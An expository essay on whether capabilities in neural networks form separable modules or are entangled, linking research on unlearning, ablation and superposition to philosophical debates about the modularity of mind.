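# Are capabilities in neural networks separate modules or entangled across the whole network?

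## What a module is and what it takes to remove a capability

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which training sets so that the function performs some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. One network usually learns to do many things. A language model may translate from Spanish, write code and answer questions about kidney disease. Researchers disagree about how a network organizes these capabilities. It may develop modules, meaning parts that each do one kind of job and work largely independently of the rest. Or most of its capabilities may use the same parts, in which case no separate part does the translating. The answer affects whether a developer can remove one capability from a trained model without harming the others.

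Suppose a developer wants a language model to lose its knowledge of virology but keep its knowledge of medicine. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem as a dual-use dilemma: the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons, so a developer who gives everyone the same model must either accept the risk or forgo the benefit. They trained an 800-million-parameter language model in which they wanted to be able to switch off four subjects, including virology.

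Whether this is possible depends on how the model stores the two subjects. If the facts about viral replication sit in values that nothing else uses, the developer can set those values to zero, and the model will answer a doctor's questions as before. If the same values also support the model's knowledge of how vaccines produce immunity, zeroing them harms both subjects. Even if the developer deletes every stored fact about a virus, the model may work some of them out again from the genetics and immunology it kept.

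### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers modifies these vectors, and a last step converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The network computes all this using its parameters, or weights, which are the same for every text. Activations are the temporary values it computes for a particular text.

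*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the usual description of what happens between the layers. Each token has a residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The stream does no processing itself, but all layers pass information to one another through it. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head reads information from one token's stream and writes it to another's. The MLP works within a single token's stream and consists of many neurons. A neuron with input weights w and output weights v computes one number, a = f(w · x), where x is the current stream and f is a simple nonlinear function, and then adds a · v to the stream.

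*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of an attention head and an MLP layer working together. The head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one token's stream, and the MLP layer combines them into a stronger signal for the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a signal is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations.

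Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained small models, with 254 million parameters in 16 layers, for the experiments in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. The residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, and each layer has 32 attention heads and 4,096 neurons. That is four neurons per dimension, a typical ratio for one layer. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons must share those dimensions.

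Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of error. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training moves all parameters a small step against the gradient, θ ← θ − η∇L, and repeats this over billions of tokens. This rule does not assign virology papers to particular parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Any separation between virology and medicine has to arise by itself, unless the developer changes the training procedure to produce it.

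### Four claims about structure

A researcher who calls a network modular may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

Functional specialization means that a network uses different components for different kinds of task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) estimated which 0.1% of MLP neurons mattered most for each of 46 tasks, in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered the domains of language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The overlap between two tasks' neurons averaged 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains.

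Informational encapsulation is a stronger property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a system is encapsulated to the extent that it cannot access information stored elsewhere while it processes its inputs, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor considered this more or less essential to a module. Specialized neurons need not be encapsulated. Han and colleagues found language neurons from the early layers onward and reasoning neurons mainly in the middle and late layers, and they suggest that the reasoning neurons work on a problem after the language neurons have parsed it. This is compatible with encapsulation, since a module may have inputs. But a reasoning neuron can read anything earlier layers have written to the residual stream, including facts retrieved for some other purpose. Training may have made it insensitive to most of this information,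 but counting overlapping neurons cannot show whether it has.

A piece of knowledge or a skill is localized if it sits in an identifiable subset of the parameters. It can be encapsulated without being localized. Two virtual machines on one server cannot read each other's data, yet they run on the same processors and memory chips, so a technician could not remove just one of them by taking out hardware. In a network, whether something counts as localized also depends on the units one examines. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. A feature that lay along one coordinate would then be spread over all of them, and one would have to search through directions rather than single coordinates to find it.

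The presence of information in a network also doesn't show that any neurons specialize in it. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) trained a simple classifier that could tell from a model's activations, with more than 85% accuracy, which of four groups of school subjects a question belonged to. But none of the 939,008 MLP neurons in their three models had more than 60% of its activity in a single subject group.

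The developer needs a capability to be separable, meaning that removing it leaves the rest intact. The same experiments show that a capability can be localized without being separable. Armstrong and colleagues found neurons that responded mainly to computer code. When they set the activations of the most code-selective 2% of neurons to zero, predictions of code became much worse, while predictions of English, Spanish and Chinese text hardly changed. But the models also got worse at mathematical word problems written in English. Their accuracy fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than it did when the researchers switched off an equal number of random neurons. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 29.3% with random neurons off and 5.3% with the code neurons off. A finding of separability therefore applies only to the abilities that were tested. The code neurons were also scattered through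 each layer, so a localized capability need not be in one place.

A capability can be separable even if no one has located it in the network. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes networks trained to predict missing parts of protein sequences, with all viral proteins left out of the training data. The viral knowledge never formed, so no one had to locate it. The networks were substantially worse at viral proteins, but they largely kept their ability to fill in the sequences of other proteins and predict the effects of mutations in them.

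### Three sources of entanglement

If removing virology from a model also harms its knowledge of medicine, the two subjects are entangled. Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement as the sharing of representations, processing pathways or parameters between what should be removed and what should be kept. They do not divide it by cause, but what a developer can do about entanglement depends on its cause. The evidence here is therefore sorted into three causes: incidental overlap, reuse and derivability. These categories are not an established taxonomy. Derivability also stretches the definition, since it can make a removal fail even when the two subjects share no parameters.

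Incidental overlap arises because a network has more features to represent than neurons or dimensions, so some unrelated features end up in directions that are not at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied an extreme case in a toy network that represents 16 features in four dimensions, with two features, A and B, in opposite directions on one axis. Deleting B's direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the squared length of A's contribution, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two features. For opposite directions ρ is −1, so nothing remains. In 30 such networks, the deletion reduced the detection of B to chance and more than doubled the error on A. At other angles, a skewed projection can delete B and keep A exactly, but in the worst case it amplifies other activity by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²).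 That minimum is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and about 7 when ρ is 0.99.

A and B are unrelated in subject matter but conflict because of compression. In principle, a wider network, a more precise edit or a training method that pushes their directions apart could resolve the conflict.

Reuse, where one mechanism serves several tasks because they need the same thing done, is harder to deal with. The code neurons are probably an example, since they may help the network follow a procedure step by step, which mathematical problems also require. Virology and medicine presumably both require interpreting dose-response data and knowing the vocabulary of cell biology, among other things. Removing parts more precisely does not help when both subjects depend on the same mechanism. The developer can leave that mechanism in place and remove only what is specific to virology, or can train a network that keeps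 a separate copy for each subject, which takes more resources.

Derivability is the possibility of inferring removed knowledge from what remains. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the example of an invented family. If a model loses the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child but retains the facts that Wyatt's father and Camila's husband are both Xavier Ross, it can still infer the lost fact. Wu and colleagues count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it does not follow, by a given set of rules, from the facts that the model retains. The four methods they tested on four models either left enough premises to deduce the target fact or removed more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. Later work, such as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), therefore traces a target fact back to its supporting premises and tries to remove only those.

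A model can also draw inferences from premises that are not neatly stated. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a language model that was further trained only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and could afterwards state that the city was Paris. Harder inferences often fail. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), Zhao, Luo and colleagues made three models forget classic computer science algorithms, one at a time, and then gave them programming problems that called for those algorithms. Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms, mostly the simpler ones, were each rebuilt by at least one model, and no model rebuilt the other nine. The models may have remembered some of the 11, since the forgetting was not guaranteed to be complete. But they had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models would probably rebuild more. Even if a network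 is perfectly modular, it may be able to derive a removed capability from what remains. To prevent this, the developer has to remove the premises as well, which for virology are largely medicine and biology.

In practice, it is hard to tell from the damage alone which source is responsible. *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) tested four methods for making a model forget individual patients, using questions drawn from 8,820 patient notes, and found that they also eroded the model's knowledge of other patients with the same condition. This could be because the model reuses general knowledge about the disease, or merely because the patients' records lie close together in the activations.

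### Removing knowledge and suppressing it

Developers have four main kinds of intervention. Ablation switches off a component, or replaces its activation with another value, to see what changes. Model editing alters selected parameters or associations so the model gives a different answer about a particular fact. Data filtering removes unwanted material from the training data before training starts. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of some material after the model has learned from it.

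In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want the field to keep a strict definition of unlearning. Let D be the training data. The forget set F is the part whose influence must be removed, and the retain set R is the rest of D. Unlearning is exact if the resulting model follows the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on R alone. Most work on language models uses "unlearning" more loosely, and also uses "retain set" for any sample of data on which performance should not drop. Zhao and colleagues summarize a typical method as minimizing L_forget + λ L_retain, where the first term rewards forgetting, the second rewards preservation, and λ sets the balance. Loss of performance on things the developer meant to keep is called collateral damage.

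Under the strict definition, the virology request can also require removing useful general skills. If virology papers also taught the model how to reason about experiments, for instance, exact unlearning must remove that skill to the extent that a model trained on R would lack it. Our developer would count that loss as damage, because they want to keep every useful skill, whichever text it came from.

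It is also hard to choose the forget set. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues, reports on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter dropped only articles labelled as biology, while a strong filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science because those articles contain biology too. A similarly strong filter for virology would delete the subject that the developer wanted to preserve.

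Any of these interventions may only suppress the knowledge, so that it stays in the parameters but no longer shows in the output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal from suppression and argues that neither guarantees the other. For example, a model that never saw a certain phone number may still produce it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. Samanta and colleagues used a toy network to show how easily suppression can be reversed. They trained the network to stop reporting feature B while its internal representation stayed fixed. Its score for telling inputs with B from inputs without it fell to 0.505, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring one parameter, the bias on B's output, raised the score to 0.815.

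Recovery, the return of supposedly removed knowledge after some further training, is therefore a standard test. Roland and colleagues trained each of their models again on about half a million tokens of the forbidden subject and measured how much knowledge came back. Because any network can learn a subject afresh, Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing the treated model with one that never had the forget set. If knowledge returns only in the treated model, it had not been removed. Even knowledge that is truly absent can be cheap to add. Further training on the missing viral families restored the protein models' lost performance for less than 80 dollars' worth of computing.

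## What the debate about modular minds argued

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the early 1980s about whether the human mind consists of modules. They relied on visual illusions, brain injuries, evolutionary reasoning and, in one case, a very small neural network, because they could not delete one subject from a person's memory and see what else was lost. Their positions imply different predictions about what a researcher should find when taking a trained network apart.

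### Fodor's modules

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) set out to revive faculty psychology, the view that several fundamentally different mechanisms produce mental life. A horizontal faculty performs one kind of operation on every subject, so the same faculty of judgment distinguishes weight from mass and torts from misdemeanors. A vertical faculty performs every operation for a single subject. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, thought that all faculties were vertical. In his view, a musician remembers tunes with a musical faculty that has its own memory, not with a general memory. Fodor found Gall's arguments against horizontal faculties weak and allowed that a mind could have both kinds.

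If a language model were like the mind as Gall described it, a developer could remove virology along with the memory and reasoning used only for it. If the model had only horizontal faculties, which are shared across subjects, only the stored facts would be specific to virology.

Fodor also warned against inferring mechanisms from a list of abilities. A person can add 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and so on without end, and presumably uses one mechanism for all these sums. Two psychologists can therefore agree about everything a mind can do and still disagree about its parts. Likewise, separate test scores for virology and medicine do not show that a language model uses separate mechanisms for the two subjects.

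According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a module, for Fodor, is a vertical faculty that has most of nine properties to an appreciable degree. It is domain specific, meaning that it deals with a narrow subject, such as color or faces. Its operation is mandatory, so an English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise. The rest of the mind has limited access to its intermediate steps, so a listener gets the meaning of a sentence without observing the analysis behind it. It is fast, taking half a second or less. It is informationally encapsulated. Its outputs are shallow, meaning that they take little computation and are not very specific, so vision might produce the concept of a dog but not that of a proton. It has a fixed neural architecture, it breaks down in characteristic ways, and it develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order.

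The most important property of a module is encapsulation, which Fodor (1985) explains with a reflex in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*. You may be certain that an old friend would never poke you in the eye, but if the friend's finger comes close enough and fast enough, you will blink, because the reflex has no access to what you know about your friend. Unlike a reflex, perception has to infer a scene from incomplete data, but beliefs may have just as little influence on it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length carry arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer after the viewer has measured both, so the process that estimates the lengths is not using the viewer's knowledge that they are equal.

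Fodor compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use that database and the current sensory input, but it can't access at least some of the information held elsewhere in the mind. Several other features of modules follow from this restriction. A module can finish sooner because it consults less information, and it runs whether or not the person wants it to because it doesn't take the person's wishes into account.

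Critics doubt that even perception is encapsulated. In one experiment the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, a cough replaced the first sound of a word in a recorded sentence. Listeners heard "wheel" when the sentence ended "eel is on the axle" and "peel" when it ended "eel is on the orange". The later word changed how they heard the earlier one, which suggests that hearing speech draws on knowledge of axles and oranges.

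### Why Fodor thought reasoning was different

Fodor did not think the whole mind was modular. He argued that belief fixation, the process of deciding what to believe, has two properties incompatible with encapsulation.

Belief fixation is isotropic, meaning that any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. Fodor's example is that botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if someone thought of a way to connect them. Butterfill (2007), in *What Are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, gives an everyday case. Sarah's absence from a conference may be good evidence that she is ill, but not once you learn that she skipped it to tour a cheese factory, a fact nobody would have listed beforehand as relevant to her health.

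It is also Quinean (after the philosopher W. V. Quine), meaning that how much support a hypothesis has depends on properties of the whole system of beliefs. Fodor names simplicity, plausibility and conservatism. Suppose two hypotheses explain an observation equally well, and a scientist prefers the one that would force fewer changes to her other beliefs. To compare them properly, she has to consider all of those beliefs.

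Fixing beliefs can require any of the available information, and an encapsulated process cannot use all of it. If modules are encapsulated, then, the systems that fix belief are not modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this argument difficult to resist and finds only one promising reply, which is to deny that modules need to be encapsulated. Fodor himself was pessimistic about a science of reasoning, because science makes progress by isolating subsystems that behave alone much as they do in place, and he thought reasoning had none. He also didn't expect reasoning to be confined to particular brain areas, since a process that can use all the available information has no reason to be in any one place.

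This position predicts that some of a language model's early processing, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, should be separable and mostly unaffected by the model's stored knowledge of the subject. The mechanisms that determine which answer is true should draw on knowledge of every kind, and damaging them should affect answers in every subject.

Isotropy also gives a reason to expect derivability. If any belief may bear on any other, then the medicine, genetics and chemistry left in a model will carry some information about the virology that a developer removed. But isotropy only concerns what is relevant in principle, and a model may still fail to find the connection. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested failed to rebuild nine of the 20 algorithms they had been made to forget. A network's stored knowledge also may not be Quinean, since editing one fact often leaves the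 facts it implies unchanged.

### Massive modularity

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, along with Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, went further than Fodor. They defended massive modularity, the view that the mind is modular throughout, including the parts that reason and plan. Cosmides and Tooby argued that natural selection would have favored a mind with many specialized systems. Our ancestors repeatedly had to solve certain problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates, and specialized systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones.

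Carruthers's argument from design derives from a 1962 paper by Herbert Simon, who imagined two watchmakers. Each builds watches of 1,000 parts, and whenever the telephone rings, the unfinished assembly falls to pieces. The first adds parts one at a time until the watch is complete. The second builds stable units of ten parts, then combines ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of those into a watch. If each added part brings a 1% chance of an interruption, the first watchmaker completes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). The second completes a ten-part unit about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and loses very little when the phone rings.

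Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much more easily if they have stable parts, and that the complex systems found in nature are usually nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within a part are much stronger than interactions between parts. One can write the interactions as a matrix A + εB, where A connects components within the same part, B connects different parts, and ε is small. Over short periods, each part behaves almost as if the others were absent. Near-decomposability comes in degrees, depending on the size of ε.

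Carruthers applied similar reasoning to the mind. Evolution builds complex systems in small steps, and each step has to improve one component without damaging the others, so a complex mind probably consists of components that can change separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two counterexamples. An animal's number of lungs cannot change by itself, because it depends on the same developmental mechanisms as body symmetry. Constraints on brain growth also seem to prevent one area from changing size independently of the rest.

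The philosopher Richard Samuels raised an objection to Cosmides and Tooby that matters more for neural networks. He pointed out that a few general problem-solving devices with access to a library of specialized programs might do as well as many specialized devices. From the outside, the two designs could look equally specialized. A developer could remove the virology programs from such a library, but the device that ran them would also run everything else.

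Fodor's own reply, the input problem, was that a mind containing only specialized modules would need a router to send each input to the right one. The router would have to examine inputs of every kind, so it could not be a specialized module itself. The psychologist H. Clark Barrett answered that a mind could do without a router. In his proposal, low-level systems put their outputs into a shared workspace, and each specialized system responds only to outputs that fit its template, much as an enzyme binds only to its own substrate.

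Barrett's workspace looks a lot like a transformer's residual stream, in which later components respond to whatever matches their weights. A shared stream is therefore weak evidence against modules, because components can share a channel and still use separate mechanisms. Proponents of modularity must also explain how information from different subjects is combined. Planning a dinner may require knowledge of chemistry, money and the guests' feelings, which a module restricted to one subject could not bring together. Carruthers suggested that people use language to combine such knowledge.

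To defend massive modularity, Carruthers had to weaken the definition of a module. He dropped shallow outputs, speed, innateness and Fodor's form of encapsulation, and later domain specificity, automatic operation and the ban on shared parts. His weaker replacement for Fodor's encapsulation, wide-scope encapsulation, lets a module draw on some but not all of the information held elsewhere. The rest of the mind still cannot access a module's internal processing, and modules are still dissociable, meaning that damage to one has little effect on the others. But if two modules share parts, a developer who wants to remove one can cleanly remove only the parts that belong to it alone.

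On this view, a trained network should contain many groups of components, each important for one kind of task, and reasoning should divide up in the same way as language. Connections should be stronger within groups than between them, and ablating one group should leave most other tasks intact. Han and colleagues found that tasks from the same domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains. This agrees with the first expectation, but counts of shared neurons do not test the predictions about connection strength and ablation.

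### The dispute about the word "module"

The two sides of the debate may not have been arguing about the same thing. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) argues that they misunderstood each other because they used "module" differently. Evolutionary psychologists use it for any functionally specialized mechanism and, according to the paper, cannot imagine what else a mind could contain. Fodor used it for processes outside the control of a central self that has beliefs and makes decisions. The paper recommends that psychologists stop using the word without qualification.

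Others think some real disagreement remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Egeland (2024) replied that most defenders of massive modularity also require domain specificity, and that some of their opponents treat it as the main criterion too. These defenders and opponents do disagree about how much of the mind consists of mechanisms for particular subjects.

Butterfill also objects that a list of properties cannot explain anything. He discusses an experiment by Ken Cheng in which disoriented rats used only the geometry of their surroundings to work out where they were, ignoring cues that they used for other purposes. Cheng proposed that rats have a module for location that takes only geometric information. If "module" just means an encapsulated process, this proposal does little more than rename the finding. Butterfill wants an account of the mechanism that would explain why the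 properties occur together. Neural network researchers can make the same mistake. If ablating some neurons harms a network's performance on virology, calling them the virology module adds nothing until someone works out what the neurons compute.

### Neural reuse

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson rejects the premise that each mental system has its own brain tissue, which makes modules attractive to anyone who wants to remove them. According to his theory of neural reuse, mechanisms that evolved or developed for one function come to serve others too. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the fusiform face area, which researchers once considered dedicated to faces but which also responds when people see cars and birds. It also cites Broca's area, known for its role in producing speech, which contributes to recognizing actions, putting them in sequence and imagining movements.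 Anderson argues that most cortical regions of any size take part in tasks from several domains.

If this is right, abilities differ mainly in the combination of brain regions they use, and they are at best weakly localized, in overlapping networks. Some kinds of module would still be possible. Anderson himself notes that a system could be domain specific and encapsulated without having its own brain region, just as several virtual machines can share one server. The philosopher John Zerilli goes further, concluding that the separable units of a brain have little in common with the modules psychologists describe. Removing such a unit would presumably take away an operation that many abilities need.

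Brain imaging can show that the same region is active during two tasks, but a region contains a great many neurons, and the two tasks may use different ones. Researchers can measure every neuron in an artificial network, but a neuron's activity in two tasks does not show whether both tasks use it or the overlap is incidental.

A network organized by reuse should have components that contribute to tasks from unrelated domains. Ablating one should partly damage several tasks that share an operation, even if they have different subjects. The code neurons of Armstrong and colleagues fit this description fairly well, since ablating them also harmed performance on mathematical word problems written in English. A double dissociation, in which damage in one place harms only the first of two tasks and damage elsewhere harms only the second, would be evidence against complete sharing. But Butterfill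 cautions that a module is usually only one of several possible explanations for such a pattern.

### Single beliefs in a small network

The argument so far has been about whole faculties, but a developer who wants to change one fact needs modularity at the level of individual facts. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that certain neural networks lack it. Connectionism is the program of modeling the mind with neural networks, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. They argued that if a certain family of connectionist models is right about human memory, beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them do not exist.

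The argument starts from how people talk about beliefs. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send e-mail and to speak to her research assistant, and it makes sense to ask which one actually made her go. Ramsey and colleagues call the assumption behind such talk propositional modularity. Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* quotes their definition, that beliefs and desires are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role". States are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose them one at a time.

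Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", were true. They encoded each sentence as a pattern over the input units. The network had only 68 connections, and every judgment went through the same four hidden units. No connection stored only one sentence. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, "fish have eggs". In everyday terms the two networks differed by one belief, but their weights differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the second network held the extra sentence.

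They concluded from this that such a network has no functionally discrete beliefs. It also seems pointless to ask which stored sentence caused a particular answer, because the same connections store all of them. If the human brain remembers facts in this way, Henry never had a separate state that was his belief about the keys, so he cannot have lost just that state.

The comparison of two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights can end up with different weights even if they learn the same sentences. Most replies have concentrated on the point about shared connections, which does not depend on the comparison.

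The philosopher Andy Clark looked for the beliefs at a higher level of description. Even if the weights are a jumble, he argued, the patterns of activity over the hidden units may fall into clusters that correspond to meaningful categories, and those clusters can help explain what the network does. In a later response to Clark, Stich restated the original claim more narrowly, saying that certain sorts of connectionist models are incompatible with the commonsense conception of belief. This leaves open whether a given network is one of them.

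Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, defended the existence of beliefs by treating a network's weights as a whole. A network with no hidden units illustrates the idea. Let w be the list of all its weights and x_p the input pattern for sentence p, and suppose the network accepts p when w · x_p exceeds a threshold. The network then accepts p when w lies on one side of a certain plane in the space of possible weights. This is a definite property of w, even though no single weight has it.

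The same picture shows when one could remove a belief p by itself. If the weights change by δ, the score of p changes when δ · x_p is not zero, and the score of another sentence q stays exactly the same when δ · x_q = 0. A δ that changes the score of p and no sentence to be kept exists whenever x_p is not a weighted sum of the patterns for those sentences. It will usually alter many weights, so a belief can be separable without belonging to any particular weight. But if the sentences to be kept include as many independent patterns as the network has weights, every possible change affects the score of at least one of them. Even then, a clean removal may be possible, because the scores may move a little without crossing the threshold.

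In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel disputed the causal step in the argument that folk psychology is false if connectionism is true. They took the argument to assume that if the connections encoding one representation are causally active, so is every other representation that the same connections encode, and they offered a specific network as a counterexample. Defenders of the argument replied that the causally discrete features of this network are not truly distributed. Egan answered that connectionism could be true without making folk psychology false.

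If Ramsey and colleagues' description fits a language model, no set of parameters holds only one fact, and zeroing any group of weights will disturb many facts. If Clark or Smolensky is right, researchers may still be able to change one fact, but only by finding the relevant pattern of activity or direction in the weights. Both sides could agree that searching for one neuron per fact is a mistake.

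### How far the comparison carries

Minds and networks differ most obviously in where their parts come from. Fodor described modules as innately specified and not assembled by learning, whereas a transformer usually starts from random weights. He wrote that experience might alter connections locally, but that it would be astonishing if it produced specialized neural architecture on a large scale. By that reasoning, a trained network should show little specialization, yet Han and colleagues found a good deal of it in models whose abilities all came from training. Fodor admitted that his argument was loose and that learning could in principle produce elaborate structure.

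Innateness may be the easiest of the nine marks to give up. Butterfill notes that some developmental psychologists treat it as a separate question from modularity. Even Fodor's favorite example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, depends partly on experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that susceptibility to the illusion varies with age and culture, and that adults in some hunter-gatherer societies of the Kalahari are nearly immune.

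The arguments from evolution apply less well to neural networks. Simon's watchmaker parable and Carruthers's argument from gradual evolution both give reasons to expect parts that can change without disturbing the rest. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters together, based on their effect on the total loss, so a change to one layer that would be harmful alone can be made alongside a compensating change in another. Ordinary training therefore puts less pressure on a network to become nearly decomposable, though it may still favor some separation where tasks interfere with each other.

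Some of Fodor's marks of modularity also don't help identify modules in a transformer. In a standard transformer, every layer runs on every token and takes a fixed number of steps, so all of its components are mandatory and fast. Encapsulation could become trivial too. An MLP layer resembles Fodor's computer with a private database in that it can use only its own weights and the stream that reaches it, but the stream may contain facts that other layers have retrieved. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that information a system draws on while it works must not count as part of its input, because otherwise every system would pass the test. A useful test for a network would be to change the information the model has about a subject and check whether the supposed module still does the same thing, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

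Fodor thought a module's limits were relatively permanent features of the mind's architecture. In a transformer, most such limits would consist of learned weights, which further training can change. A skill that doesn't use the model's other knowledge may therefore start using it after fine-tuning.

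## Why features share neurons: theory and small networks

The small network that Ramsey and colleagues trained had a distributed representation, in which each sentence was a pattern over several units and each unit was part of the pattern for many sentences. A feature spread out this way may still be easy to remove.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a two-neuron network that stores two features, each on its own neuron, and then rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, which makes it polysemantic. Zeroing one neuron would remove half the squared length of each feature. But the two directions are still at right angles, so deleting one direction would leave the other unchanged.

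Removal gets harder when the directions overlap, as some must in superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) connects superposition to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has components. This recovery is possible if most of the components are zero.

### A network that packs features together

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed when training produces superposition. They trained a small network to compress a list of features and then rebuild it. The input x has n features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes h = Wx, a list of only m numbers, where m is smaller than n. It then reconstructs the input as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Column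 i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimizes

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

When features were active most of the time, the network represented the m most important ones in directions at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network represented more than m of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. A version without the ReLU never represented more than m features.

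An example with two features and one dimension shows why sharing can help. Let W = [1, −1], so that the first feature pushes h up and the second pushes it down. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, both readings are correct. If both are active, they cancel and both readings are zero. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error when each feature is independently active with probability p. The error is 2p² if the features share the dimension and p if the network stores one feature and ignores the other, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. For features that are active 1% of the time, sharing makes the error 50 times smaller. Most properties of text, such as mentioning a virus, are at least that rare.

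Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, which predicts the feature from a weighted sum of activations. In this small example, the best linear probe explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU reading approaches perfect accuracy as they become rarer. So a linear probe can predict a feature poorly even when the feature is still available to the network, which matters when checking whether a removal worked.

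Shi and colleagues note that features that seldom appear together can take opposite directions with little interference, while features that often appear together may need separate directions or may end up pointing the same way. This applies whatever the features' subjects, so virology might share a direction with opera. Removing knowledge of virology could then damage knowledge of opera, and a developer who tested only subjects close to virology would miss the loss.

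In larger versions of the experiment, with 400 features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected this geometry was partly specific to their model and wrote that it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks.

### What deleting a direction costs

When a network has to fit five equally important features into two dimensions, and each is active 5% of the time, it arranges their directions in a pentagon, with neighbors 72 degrees apart. If two neighboring features are fully active, reading one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the other contributes cos 72° ≈ 0.31 (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

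Deleting one feature's direction leaves its two neighbors with about 90% of their squared length and the other two features, at 144 degrees, with only about 35%, by the same 1 − ρ² formula as in Samanta and colleagues' toy network. The damage goes beyond this loss of length, because all four surviving features now lie on a single line, two pointing each way. A value of 0.59 on that line could mean that the feature at 144 degrees is fully active or that the neighbor pointing the same way is at 62% of its strength, and the remaining signal isn't enough to tell which.

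A language model has far more dimensions. Suppose its residual stream has 4,096 and its features point in random directions. The squared cosine between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so deleting one direction removes on average about 1/4,096, or 0.02%, of any other feature's squared length. The most affected of 100,000 features would lose only about half a percent.

Deleting 400 random directions removes a 400-dimensional subspace. Every other feature then loses about 400/4,096 of its squared length, or roughly 10%. The space is so large that nearly all features would lose between 8% and 12%. Deleting 2,048 directions would remove about half of each feature's squared length.

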